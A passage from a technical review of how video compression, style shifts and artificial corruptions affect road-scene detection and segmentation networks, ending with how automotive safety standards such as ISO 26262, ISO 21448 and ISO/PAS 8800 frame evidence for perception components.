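with each quantity summed over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another.

The average score was significantly lower than on the original video even at QP 18, their mildest setting, which most people would regard as high quality. The researchers fitted a curve to the loss in percentage points, which can be written as

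loss = 2.97 / (1 − QP/52) − 4.32

The loss is 0.2 points at QP 18, 2.7 at QP 30 and 11.1 at QP 42. The loss at QP 18 is statistically significant but very small. The videos were general test sequences, including basketball, so the curve can't be applied to a driving system. Its shape is still informative, because each further increase in QP adds a larger loss than the previous one.

Tanaka and colleagues needed uncompressed video because a second compression has a different effect from the first. If X is the original signal, and N₁ and N₂ are the errors from two rounds of compression, the final image is

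Y = X + N₁ + N₂

Comparing an already compressed image with a recompressed copy shows only the effect of the second compression. This limits tests on many common benchmarks, including ImageNet and COCO. Their photographs are already JPEGs, so a baseline score on them doesn't measure performance on raw camera images. Fischer and colleagues chose Cityscapes for their compression tests partly because it provides uncompressed images.

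### Lost information and unfamiliar artefacts

A network could do worse on a compressed image because compression has removed detail it needs, or because it has never learned to interpret the artefacts. A better codec or a higher bitrate would address the lost detail, while training on compressed images could address the unfamiliar artefacts. Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues separated the two causes in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (2023) by testing networks before and after fine-tuning them on compressed images.

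The study measured compression in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour image has 24, and the strongest setting reduced that to 0.1. At that rate, a Cityscapes image of two million pixels would shrink from about 6.3 megabytes to 26 kilobytes. The study tested a segmentation network with a small Swin transformer backbone on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each compression level.

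With the best codec they tested, which itself uses a neural network, the mIoU fell from 44.5 to 30.5 at 0.1 bits per pixel. (The body of the paper rounds the lower figure to 31.) Fine-tuning raised it to 42. The share of the loss recovered is

(42 − 30.5) / (44.5 − 30.5) = 11.5 / 14 = 82%

Most of the loss therefore occurred because the network hadn't been trained on such images. Longer training alone doesn't explain the gain, since extra training on the original images didn't improve the segmentation network. The diffusion experiment on Cityscapes supports the same conclusion, because training on diffused images recovered more than two thirds of what DeepLabV3+ had lost.

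The other 2.5 points are an upper estimate of how much the lost information lowered the average score, because better training might recover some of them. Recovering those points would not restore the missing detail. A fine-tuned network may learn that a vague dark patch on a sidewalk is usually a person, which would raise its average score, but it could still be wrong about a particular patch in front of the car.

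The conventional codec BPG did the least damage to image classification but the most to detection and segmentation. A detector fine-tuned on BPG images still did worse than an ordinary detector on images from the neural codecs. An engineer therefore can't use classification results to choose a codec for segmentation. The tests did not include JPEG or H.264, so the 82% should not be applied to them without another experiment.

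### Training on compressed street images

Fischer and colleagues ran the closest road-scene equivalent in 2021. They compressed Cityscapes images with VVC, coding each image separately, and tested Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object it finds. Both had ResNet-50 backbones. The compressed test images ranged from QP 22 to QP 47. The researchers either trained the networks on a mix of original and compressed images from the start or trained them on originals and then fine-tuned them on compressed images. They also tried compressing the training images with JPEG 2000 instead of VVC.

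The table gives the average gain over ordinary training, in percentage points of average precision, at equal bitrates and for QPs between 22 and 37.

| Training with compressed images | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| VVC, mixed in from the start | 3.07 | 3.08 |
| VVC, fine-tuning | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| JPEG 2000, mixed in from the start | 2.01 | 2.38 |

Fine-tuned Faster R-CNN could match the ordinary version with almost 48% less data. Training with the wrong codec brought over half the benefit, so part of what the networks learned applies to lossy compression in general, while the rest seems to depend on the codec. If a developer changes a car's video encoder, earlier training may not have prepared the network equally well for the new one.

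The new training methods used 10,000 more iterations than ordinary training. The extra iterations may have contributed a little to the gains but are unlikely to explain them, because the ordinary Mask R-CNN remained the best on uncompressed images. The score weights each class by how often it appears in the test set, so common types of road user dominate it, and a method could improve the average without improving results for rare ones.

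Sakthi and colleagues measured how storing training video in compressed form affects a YOLOv7 detector. They used WoodScape, a dataset from four fisheye cameras around a car, with 5,762 images for training and 2,472 others for testing. A detector trained on images compressed separately with HEVC at QP 20 did almost as well on the original images as one trained without compression. At QP 30, its mAP was 1.1 points lower.

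At QP 30, compression lowered mAP by 0.6 points in the central region and by 1.4 points near the edge, where the fisheye lens distorts objects most. Cars use fisheye cameras to see what is close beside them, so the edge of the image can contain a cyclist next to the door. An average over the whole frame understates the loss near the edge.

The study also tested detectors on compressed images. At QP 40, a detector trained on originals scored 33.3, down from about 38 without compression, and one trained at QP 30 scored 34.0. Training on compressed images therefore recovered only about 15% of the loss, compared with 82% in Janeiro and colleagues' segmentation test. One likely reason is that Janeiro and colleagues trained and tested at the same compression level, but the codecs, tasks and amounts of training also differed.

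### Fisheye video and compression ratios

Sakthi and colleagues also measured how much data the codecs saved with a detector trained only on uncompressed images. They compared WoodScape with FishEye8K, a set of videos from fixed traffic cameras. All results below for compressed images are at QP 30.

| Images | Codec | Compression ratio | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape (car) | None | 1 | 38.1 |
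| | HEVC, separate frames | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| | HEVC, prediction between frames | 51.2 | 35.8 |
| | H.264, prediction between frames | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| FishEye8K (fixed cameras) | None | 1 | 29.1 |
| | HEVC, separate frames | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| | HEVC, prediction between frames | 88.6 | 27.5 |
| | H.264, prediction between frames | 74.1 | 27.9 |

Prediction between frames made HEVC about six times as efficient on the fixed cameras, because the background hardly changes. On the car, it saved only another 15% of the data and lowered mAP by a further 1.4 points. The researchers attribute this to the moving camera, the lens and gaps of more than a second between WoodScape's frames.

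Video in a car usually comes from a moving camera at 30 frames per second. One dataset lacks the frame rate and the other lacks the motion, so Sakthi and colleagues call for a dataset with both. Until someone tests such video, the ratio of 88.6 is a result for traffic surveillance, and quoting it for a vehicle would be a mistake.

Other automotive studies found broadly similar results at moderate settings. Sakthi and colleagues cite two. In one, H.264 and HEVC at QPs below 29 had no significant effect on Faster R-CNN. In the other, a 2011 study of infrared night vision that long predates current detectors, pedestrian detection suffered negligibly with H.264 at 0.5 megabits per second and with JPEG at 1 megabit per second. These figures are useful for choosing settings to test, but they don't provide a general limit below which compression is harmless.

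### Pedestrians, cyclists and other small objects

Quantisation removes weak, fine patterns first, so detection of small and distant road users should degrade before detection of nearby cars. The available tests mostly support this, though few report exact figures. In Fischer and colleagues' example of missed small objects, the Mask R-CNN trained on compressed images still detected them at QP 42, but one selected image cannot establish a detection rate.

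Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) studied compression for remote driving in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*. 5G upload speeds were below 10 megabits per second in almost 70% of their measurements, although a vehicle's cameras and lidar can produce hundreds of megabits per second. They then tested BEVFusion, a network that combines six camera views into a map seen from above and can also use lidar. Its image backbone is a Swin transformer. They compressed the images with Motion JPEG, which codes every frame separately.

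With cameras alone, detection worsened for every class as compression increased, especially for pedestrians and motorcycles. The quality of the drivable area and pedestrian crossings in the road map also fell markedly. The study's quality parameter ran from 5 (mildest compression) to 30 (strongest), the reverse of the usual JPEG scale, where lower numbers mean stronger compression.

The test used only 81 samples from nuScenes, an urban driving dataset, and that is too few to estimate the effect on each class precisely. nuScenes also distributes its camera images as JPEGs, so the experiment measured the effect of compressing images that were already compressed. The pattern for pedestrians is plausible and relevant, but the size of the loss needs to be confirmed on a larger set of uncompressed images.

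*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that H.265 reduced object detection much more than H.264 did, and that bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality. H.265 normally gives a better picture than H.264 at the same bitrate, so this result doesn't mean it is the worse codec. A fair comparison would count how many bicycles are detectable with each codec at the same bitrate.

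None of these studies reports detection rates by distance for compressed road images, even though distance determines how much time a car has to brake. An engineer could measure these rates by sorting labelled pedestrians by their height in pixels and comparing misses before and after compression.

### CNNs and transformers on compressed images

No published study appears to have compared a CNN and a transformer with the same size, pretraining and training on the same compressed road-scene images. The existing evidence comes either from road-scene tests of unmatched networks or from tests of matched networks on other kinds of images.

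The main source for road scenes is still Cityscapes-C, which applies 16 kinds of artificial corruption to Cityscapes images. In 2021, Xie and colleagues reported that SegFormer-B5, the largest SegFormer model, had an mIoU of 82.4 on clean images and 58.8 under JPEG compression, so it kept 71% of its clean score. It scored 78.5 in artificial fog and 81.0 with altered brightness. JPEG compression was the fifth most damaging of the 16 corruptions.

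The JPEG figure is an average over five strengths, which the corruption code sets at qualities from 25 down to 7, so it reflects heavy compression. *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (2024) explains that SegFormer's noise scores average only the three mildest of the five strengths, so the noise and JPEG figures are not directly comparable.

Xie and colleagues took the results for DeepLabV3+ from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) instead of training matched networks themselves, so their comparison combines the effects of architecture, size and training. In the 2019 benchmark, JPEG also behaved differently from the other digital corruptions. In one group of CNNs, errors under JPEG were 7% to 33% larger than those of the reference network. GSCNN, a CNN with a separate branch for object outlines, did very well on digital corruptions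 except JPEG.

*Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) offers a possible explanation. Its training method blends street images with a flat colour for each class, which weakens texture and should make a network rely more on shape. The method improved robustness to several corruptions but not to JPEG. The paper attributes this to the flat patches that JPEG creates on roads and cars, because the edges of these patches look like new shapes. This explanation is based on visual inspection, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, relying less on texture would not be enough to protect a transformer from strong JPEG compression.

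Hamscher and colleagues (2025) found that SegFormer withstood corruptions of Cityscapes images better than DeepLabV3+, and that training on restyled images greatly narrowed the gap, but the corruptions they illustrate are blur and noise, not compression. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) compares CNN and transformer systems on Cityscapes at different bitrates. These systems use a learned codec, so the results don't show how an ordinary network would handle JPEG or H.264.

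*DiffSeg30k* (2025) found that JPEG compression severely reduced the mIoU of both SegFormer and DeepLabV3+. The models' task was to find regions that an image generator had edited and to identify the generator. The result is a poor guide to road scenes because this task may depend on faint traces that compression easily destroys, whereas a bus remains visible at moderate quality.

The best matched comparison uses pretrained backbones. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested networks from CLIP and DINOv2, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers compressed an image to different degrees and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means that compression does not change the embedding, and the maximum is 1.

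CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its ResNets of similar size for JPEG and all eight other alterations. Because both kinds of network were trained on the same data, this is better evidence for an effect of architecture than the Cityscapes-C comparison. But the comparison used ResNets, so it doesn't show how a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt would do.

The radius also depended on pretraining. For two transformers of the same size, the average radius under JPEG was 0.038 with DINOv2 and 0.084 with CLIP. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Comparing radii between DINOv2 and CLIP is less certain than comparing them within CLIP, because different training can spread embeddings out differently.

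JPEG compression lowered accuracy on ImageNet only modestly. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 65.1% for a CLIP transformer, averaged over the strengths tested, and from 86.6% to 84.6% for a larger DINOv2 transformer. *Beyond Classification* (2025) also reports that a small DINOv2 transformer tolerated JPEG well. These results make DINOv2 a promising backbone for a camera system with compressed images, but Liu and colleagues' measure summarises the whole image in one embedding. That embedding could stay almost the same even if compression erased a pedestrian 20 pixels high.

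## Whether robustness to one shift predicts robustness to another

No developer can test a network on every kind of image it may be given, so it would save a lot of work if a good result on one kind of shift carried over to others. The usual reason for expecting this is that style shifts, noise, blur and compression all damage texture. In July 2025, Hamscher and colleagues tested part of this idea by training segmentation networks on street images repainted in the style of random paintings.

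### Repainting street images

Their method, adaptive instance normalisation, changes an image's features instead of its pixels. The early layers of a CNN, f, turn the image into many channels, each of which maps where one visual pattern occurs and how strongly. For a street image c and a painting s, the method computes new values for each channel:

z = σ(f(s)) · (f(c) − μ(f(c))) / σ(f(c)) + μ(f(s))

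Here μ is the channel's mean over the whole image and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the street image, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the painting. A value of 13 at a kerb is 1.5 standard deviations above the street image's mean, so it becomes 4 + 1.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the painting's mean. The channel stays strongest in the same places, which preserves the layout, but its average strength and variation now match the painting's. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into an image.

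The regional version, later used in the near-infrared experiments, divides the image into Voronoi cells, the same kind of polygons used in cue decomposition. Each cell has a set probability of being repainted, and different cells can take different styles. Repainting doesn't move any objects, so the labels remain correct. Hamscher and colleagues used 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 cells per image, where 1 means repainting the whole image in one style. With 16 cells, they also varied the share repainted.

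The researchers trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B1 from random weights, with three copies for each condition, and tested them on ordinary Cityscapes images. They varied the share of repainted cells only for DeepLabV3+. The shape-bias score comes from cue decomposition.

| Training images | DeepLabV3+ mIoU | DeepLabV3+ shape bias | SegFormer mIoU | SegFormer shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.40 | 0.48 | 67.80 | 0.65 |
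| 16 cells, 25% repainted | 71.93 | 0.61 | – | – |
| 16 cells, 50% repainted | 71.10 | 0.66 | – | – |
| 16 cells, 75% repainted | 66.16 | 0.68 | – | – |
| 16 cells, all repainted | 63.44 | 0.79 | 56.65 | 0.78 |
| 4 cells, all repainted | 63.05 | 0.79 | 58.11 | 0.81 |
| Whole image, one style | 59.90 | 0.77 | 59.15 | 0.81 |
| Mild diffusion | 52.41 | 0.84 | 55.57 | 0.82 |

Repainting half of the 16 cells raised DeepLabV3+'s shape-bias score considerably and lowered its mIoU by about three points. Repainting all 16 lowered mIoU by 11 points. IoU fell by 2 points on cars, 8 on people, 14 on traffic signs, 18 on traffic lights and 26 on motorcycles. A developer who adopts full repainting to prepare for unusual images therefore loses accuracy on normal ones, mostly in small or rare classes.

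### Corruptions and attacks

Hamscher and colleagues then applied the same five corruptions as the cue-decomposition benchmark: reduced contrast, random noise, blurring, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and phase noise. Lossy compression was not among them. Their corruption score is the average percentage of its mIoU that a network keeps under corruption. Repainting 16 cells raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 27.08 to 53.91, and repainting 4 cells raised SegFormer's from 32.54 to 57.80.

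Part of this gain comes from dividing by a lower ordinary mIoU. Multiplying the scores by the mIoUs in the table gives DeepLabV3+ an average of about 20 points on corrupted images before repainting and 34 after. That is a 70% increase, while the score almost doubled. SegFormer's average rose from about 22 to 34.

The gains also differed by corruption. Partial repainting helped about as much as full repainting against noise. But DeepLabV3+ networks trained on partly repainted images handled blur hardly any better than the ordinary network did, and full repainting helped only a little with blur. Blur is probably the closest of the five corruptions to compression, because both remove fine detail, although JPEG also adds edges. The large average gain is therefore a poor reason to expect a similar gain on compressed images.

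The researchers also tried adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They used the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L measures the network's error, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase L. The attack moves every value by ε in the direction that increases L. Among the DeepLabV3+ networks, those trained with 25% or 50% of the cells repainted were the most robust to it. SegFormers trained on any repainted images kept roughly 80% of their pixel accuracy, and stronger attacks barely reduced it further. A larger ε should normally do more damage, so a single step may be too crude to find these networks' weaknesses. Attacks that take many small steps would be a better test.

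### Whether shape bias is the cause

Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with corruption robustness in networks trained on repainted images, but their DeepLabV3+ results include a clear exception. Repainting whole images gave almost the same shape-bias score as repainting 16 cells (0.77 compared with 0.79) but left corruption robustness close to that of the ordinary network. Networks trained on diffused images do not fit the correlation either. They had the highest shape-bias scores, partly because the score itself uses diffused images, yet DeepLabV3+ gained little corruption robustness from this training, and both architectures were less robust to attack after it than after any other training.

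The whole-image result may help explain an older disagreement. *StyleLess layer* (Rebut, Bursuc and Pérez, 2021) notes that the Painting-by-Numbers paper found style transfer less suitable for segmentation, while another team found that it made object detectors more robust. How the style transfer is done seems to matter, as does the network, since SegFormer did best with one or four styles per image.

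The strongest evidence against shape bias as the cause comes from image classification. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained copies of a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories. All the copies trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them. Some also trained on edge maps (black-and-white drawings of the outlines in a photograph), and others on repainted photographs, repainted edge maps or combinations of these. The researchers counted how often each copy answered by shape on 100 cue-conflict images and measured its average accuracy under 15 corruptions, including JPEG compression.

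| Additional training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.69% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 78.96% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.55% |

Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the number of shape answers and accuracy under corruption is about −0.1. Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy under corruption, and the most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues found much the same with three other CNNs.

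They conclude that repainting works because it makes the training images more varied, and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. The table supports this, since repainting the edge maps raised accuracy under corruption by almost ten points. Styles borrowed from other training photographs also worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Variety could also explain the exception on Cityscapes. Hamscher and colleagues repainted their 2,975 training images once, before training, so the whole-image version contained at most 2,975 repaintings, compared with 47,600 in the version with 16 cells. But variety alone doesn't explain why SegFormer's robustness fell as the number of cells increased beyond four.

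A network can also do well on a corruption simply because its training images looked similar. On Cityscapes, the networks trained on diffused images did best on blur, which is unsurprising because diffusion is a kind of blurring. Repainting could prepare a network for reduced contrast in the same way, since repainting changes the mean and spread of feature values and reducing contrast changes those of pixel values.

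Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained only on photographs and retrained just the scale and offset of its normalisation layers on one corruption at a time, leaving its convolution filters unchanged. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% when the corruption was blur, and from 61% to 83% when it was speckle noise. The filters could evidently already extract the necessary information. This is useful to a developer who knows which distortion to expect, but a high score on a corruption used in training is weak evidence of robustness to any other.

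Using shape may still contribute to robustness. Edge maps look very different from photographs, so training on them could have weakened other useful features and hidden a benefit from shape. No experiment here changed only a network's use of shape, so the results rule out shape bias as a sufficient cause of robustness but not as a contributing one.

Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared 48 models and found that no single bias, including shape bias, explained how well they generalised. It also found many outliers in the correlations that earlier papers had reported. When Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture from cue-conflict images, ordinary networks' shape-bias scores rose about as much as training on repainted images would have raised them, although the networks hadn't changed. A higher score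 after training on repainted images therefore doesn't prove that a network recognises shapes better. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on ordinary images made more use of both shape and texture, which is a reason not to suppress texture for its own sake. Researchers still try to increase robustness by strengthening shape bias, as in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025).

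### Correlations between corruptions

Even if shape bias doesn't reliably predict robustness, results on one corruption might predict results on another. The cue-decomposition benchmark of Heinert and colleagues allows a rough check because it reports each corruption separately. In nine representative networks from their Cityscapes comparison, the share of mIoU kept under blur and the share kept under noise have a rank correlation of about 0.5. This correlation comes mostly from the three transformers, which did better than the other six networks on both corruptions. Among those six, the correlation is about −0.6, but they differ too little for the negative sign to mean much.

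Robustness to blur and robustness to the filter that keeps only fine detail have a correlation of about −0.1 across the nine. These two corruptions remove opposite parts of the image, so a network can do well on one by relying on what the other removes. Consistent with this, the shape-bias score correlated at 0.885 with robustness to blur and at −0.137 with robustness to the fine-detail filter over all the Cityscapes networks. Its correlation of 0.809 with average robustness does not show this difference.

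### Real weather, cameras and cities

Artificial corruptions would be most valuable if they predicted performance in conditions that are hard to film. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes with 26 combinations of architecture and backbone. They applied 15 corruptions at medium strength to Cityscapes images, and also tested the same networks on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

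| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, perhaps because the frost corruption lays a semi-transparent image over the scene. The low figure for night is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

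Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, repeats the conclusion and adds that researchers therefore don't need to collect images in those real conditions. This goes too far, at least for driving, because fog and darkness are two of the conditions that matter most, and the matching corruptions predicted robustness to them poorly.

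The correlations also compare mIoU itself, not the share of it that each network kept. Suppose every network kept 70% of its ordinary mIoU under artificial corruption and 50% in real weather. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the networks would be equally robust, because those with higher ordinary mIoU would also score higher under both shifts. Differences in ordinary mIoU probably explain some of the 0.759 correlation. Repeating the analysis with the share of mIoU kept would show how much.

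There is some evidence that reducing a network's dependence on style helps in bad weather. Rebut and colleagues gave driving networks extra layers that learn to remove style from the features. They measured style by how strongly different feature channels are active together, information that style transfer also uses. In most of their tests, the added layers improved detection or segmentation in fog and rain that the networks had not seen in training. But the result concerns one training method, and it doesn't show that a network's score on repainted images predicts its score in rain.

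There is less evidence for a new camera or city. Agnihotri and colleagues left lens defects to future work, and they describe the ACDC scenes as similar to those in Cityscapes, so their study does not test an unfamiliar city. The near-infrared experiments did involve a new camera, and repainting helped all three networks, but the training images came from a game and nobody measured the same networks' robustness to corruption. Whether a corruption score predicts performance with a new camera is therefore unknown.

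### Style and compression on the same networks

No published study appears to have tested the same road-scene networks on both style shifts and ordinary image or video compression and reported how the results correlate. Agnihotri and colleagues included JPEG among their 15 corruptions but did not report a correlation for it alone.

The indirect evidence conflicts. Mummadi and colleagues report that the pattern they found held across all 15 corruptions, so training on repainted photographs seems to have helped their classifiers with JPEG too. Painting-by-Numbers, which also weakens texture, did not help segmentation networks with JPEG. Both results could be right, because the two methods alter images differently and segmentation depends more than classification on the local detail that JPEG damages.

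Hamscher and colleagues have published their code, so the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Someone could compress the Cityscapes test images at a range of JPEG qualities and H.264 settings, run the DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer networks from each training condition, and compare the drops in performance with the corruption scores. Including networks trained on compressed images would show whether repainting adds any benefit beyond training on compression directly. Until then, robustness to style shifts is a reason to hope that a network will tolerate compression, but it can't replace a compression test.

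### What a correlation means for one network

A correlation across many networks is most useful for choosing between them. A team with 20 candidates and little footage of snow could reasonably start with those that do best on artificial snow. Predicting how one particular network will perform is much harder. If the real-weather scores of a group of networks have a standard deviation of s, the typical error that remains after using the artificial score to predict them is

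s · √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. With an invented s of 8 points of mIoU, a correlation of 0.759 reduces the typical error from 8 points to 5.2. A network with a predicted score of 50 could then easily score anywhere between 40 and 60. With the correlation of 0.349 for fog, the error is still 7.5 points, so the artificial test adds almost nothing.

The formula also assumes that the new network resembles those in the sample. Training a network specifically to do well on artificial corruptions changes the relationship that the correlation describes. Training DeepLabV3+ on wholly repainted images had the same effect, raising its shape-bias score to a level associated with high robustness in other networks while barely changing its robustness.

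Finally, a correlation coefficient does not measure how good the scores are. 26 networks could rank in exactly the same order on artificial snow as on real snow, even if all of them missed most of the pedestrians in real snow.

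## What a safety case requires of a perception component

A developer who has picked the best of 26 networks still has to show that it detects people reliably enough for a particular vehicle. The reliability required depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the roads it uses, so engineers work it out from the accident they want to prevent.

### From a collision to a limit on missed frames

Take the campus shuttle from the earlier example, with its top speed of 20 km/h. It must not hit a pedestrian standing on a crossing, so it has to detect the pedestrian early enough to stop. Suppose it slows by 2.01 m/s² when braking comfortably and by 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, the figures that Salay and colleagues used for their test vehicle, and that it should normally stop four metres short of the person. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, it has to start braking at a distance of

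d = v² / 2a + 4 = 5.56² / (2 × 2.01) + 4 = 11.7 metres

An emergency stop takes 5.4 metres, so the shuttle will hit the pedestrian if it starts braking any closer than that. It takes 1.13 seconds to travel from 11.7 metres away to 5.4 metres away. If the computer and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the camera records 10 frames per second, the shuttle can still stop in time if the detector misses the pedestrian in up to eight frames in a row. Once a pedestrian is within 11.7 metres, the detector must therefore not miss them in nine consecutive frames. The calculation ignores earlier detections and other sensors, which could make the limit less strict.

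The developer then has to show that such runs are rare enough throughout the ODD, and an average miss rate isn't enough for this. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of nine in a row is 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. But the average would also be 5% if the detector never saw people in dark clothing and they made up 5% of pedestrians, and the shuttle would then fail to see one pedestrian in 20.

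An mIoU score is even further from what the developer needs, because it has no link to braking distance and doesn't account for how far away a pedestrian is or the order of the frames. It is useful for comparing versions of a network during development. The derivation, however, requires braking tests for the vehicle, along with the detector's miss rates by distance and the lengths of its runs of consecutive misses, all measured under the conditions of the route. If the camera link uses video coding, the test also requires continuous video coded in the same way, because an error that the codec carries from frame to frame could cause a run of misses.

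### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software fault. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers use the standard to rate a hazardous event. They grade the severity of the injuries from S0 to S3, the likelihood of the situation from E1 to E4, and the difficulty of avoiding harm from C0 to C3. These grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D for the highest risks. Most low-risk combinations receive no level and fall under quality management (QM). A driverless shuttle that hits pedestrians on a busy crossing could reasonably receive S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D.

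A network that misses a child in an image made blocky by compression may be working as designed. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such shortcomings and the conditions that trigger them. Strong compression or an unfamiliar image style would count as a triggering condition. Developers set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, such as the system being no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and divide it into measurable targets for different kinds of scenario.

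Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show why a developer needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In their example, a car wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road close to a motorway. Under ISO 26262, they rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. This combination gives QM (quality management), which carries no integrity level. Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further assessment because neither its severity nor its controllability is rated zero. A perception component without an integrity level can therefore still belong in the safety case.

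ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to components that use AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project. The table of contents includes categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets, the choice of metrics and thresholds, and virtual versus physical testing. The document sets no universal pass mark for mIoU. ISO already lists it for revision.

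The contents list has no separate clause on robustness, though an annex covers the safety-related properties of AI systems. Abbaspour and colleagues treat robustness as one of these properties and write a sample requirement for it. The component that checks whether the car is inside its ODD must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when camera images are blurred or noisy, when there is light to moderate rain or fog, or when satellite positioning is off by up to five metres. The 1% figure is their own illustration, not an ISO limit.

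ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards. One of these is ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems, which was in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. In the shuttle example, the vehicle-level analysis would identify the collision at the crossing, and ISO/PAS 8800 would guide the requirements and tests for the detector.

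Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, cite a comparison in which UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, suggests building the product around the safety case, whereas developers can read ISO 26262 as allowing them to write the argument just before deployment. They acknowledge that ISO 26262 also allows earlier work on the argument. The order matters because a team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever it has. For example, a team with a good Cityscapes score might look for a claim the score could support and never measure runs of missed pedestrians.

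### Robustness evidence for a stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, applies the ISO document to a camera that detects stop signs. Hawkins also helped to develop AMLAS, a method for building a machine-learning component's safety case alongside the component itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains AMLAS with the same stop-sign example. The six stages of AMLAS contribute to the evidence on robustness as follows.

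| AMLAS stage | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The component's safety requirements and the conditions of use |
| Requirements | The range of conditions over which the component has to perform |
| Data | Images that cover this range |
| Learning | A model that meets the requirements on internal test data |
| Verification | Results on data that the model's developers did not prepare |
| Deployment | A check that the component still meets its requirements in the vehicle |

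Developers can return to an earlier stage at any point. If verification reveals a condition in which the model fails, they can revise the robustness requirement, collect more images and retrain.

The scoping stage starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The example derives three requirements from this number, the frame rate and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The wording of the third requirement follows Paterson and colleagues, whose version is clearer than BSI's. At 10 frames per second, a 1% rate would still produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle's decision system has to combine several frames before braking.

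Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Because mAP is a combined score, a detector can make up for missed signs with, for example, more accurate boxes. Hawkins acknowledges that the threshold needs justification and proposes to show that a box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement would also break the 1.2-metre limit. That would not show that every detector meeting the mAP requirement stays within 1.2 metres, which is what the safety case must establish.

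For robustness, the detector has to reach the same mAP across a table of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements call for images of every viable one for every class of sign. With 43 classes, there could be up to 74,304 cases, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset, though many combinations may not be viable. The example fills gaps in the data with artificial fog and with rain and glare from generative AI, and people check a random sample of the results.

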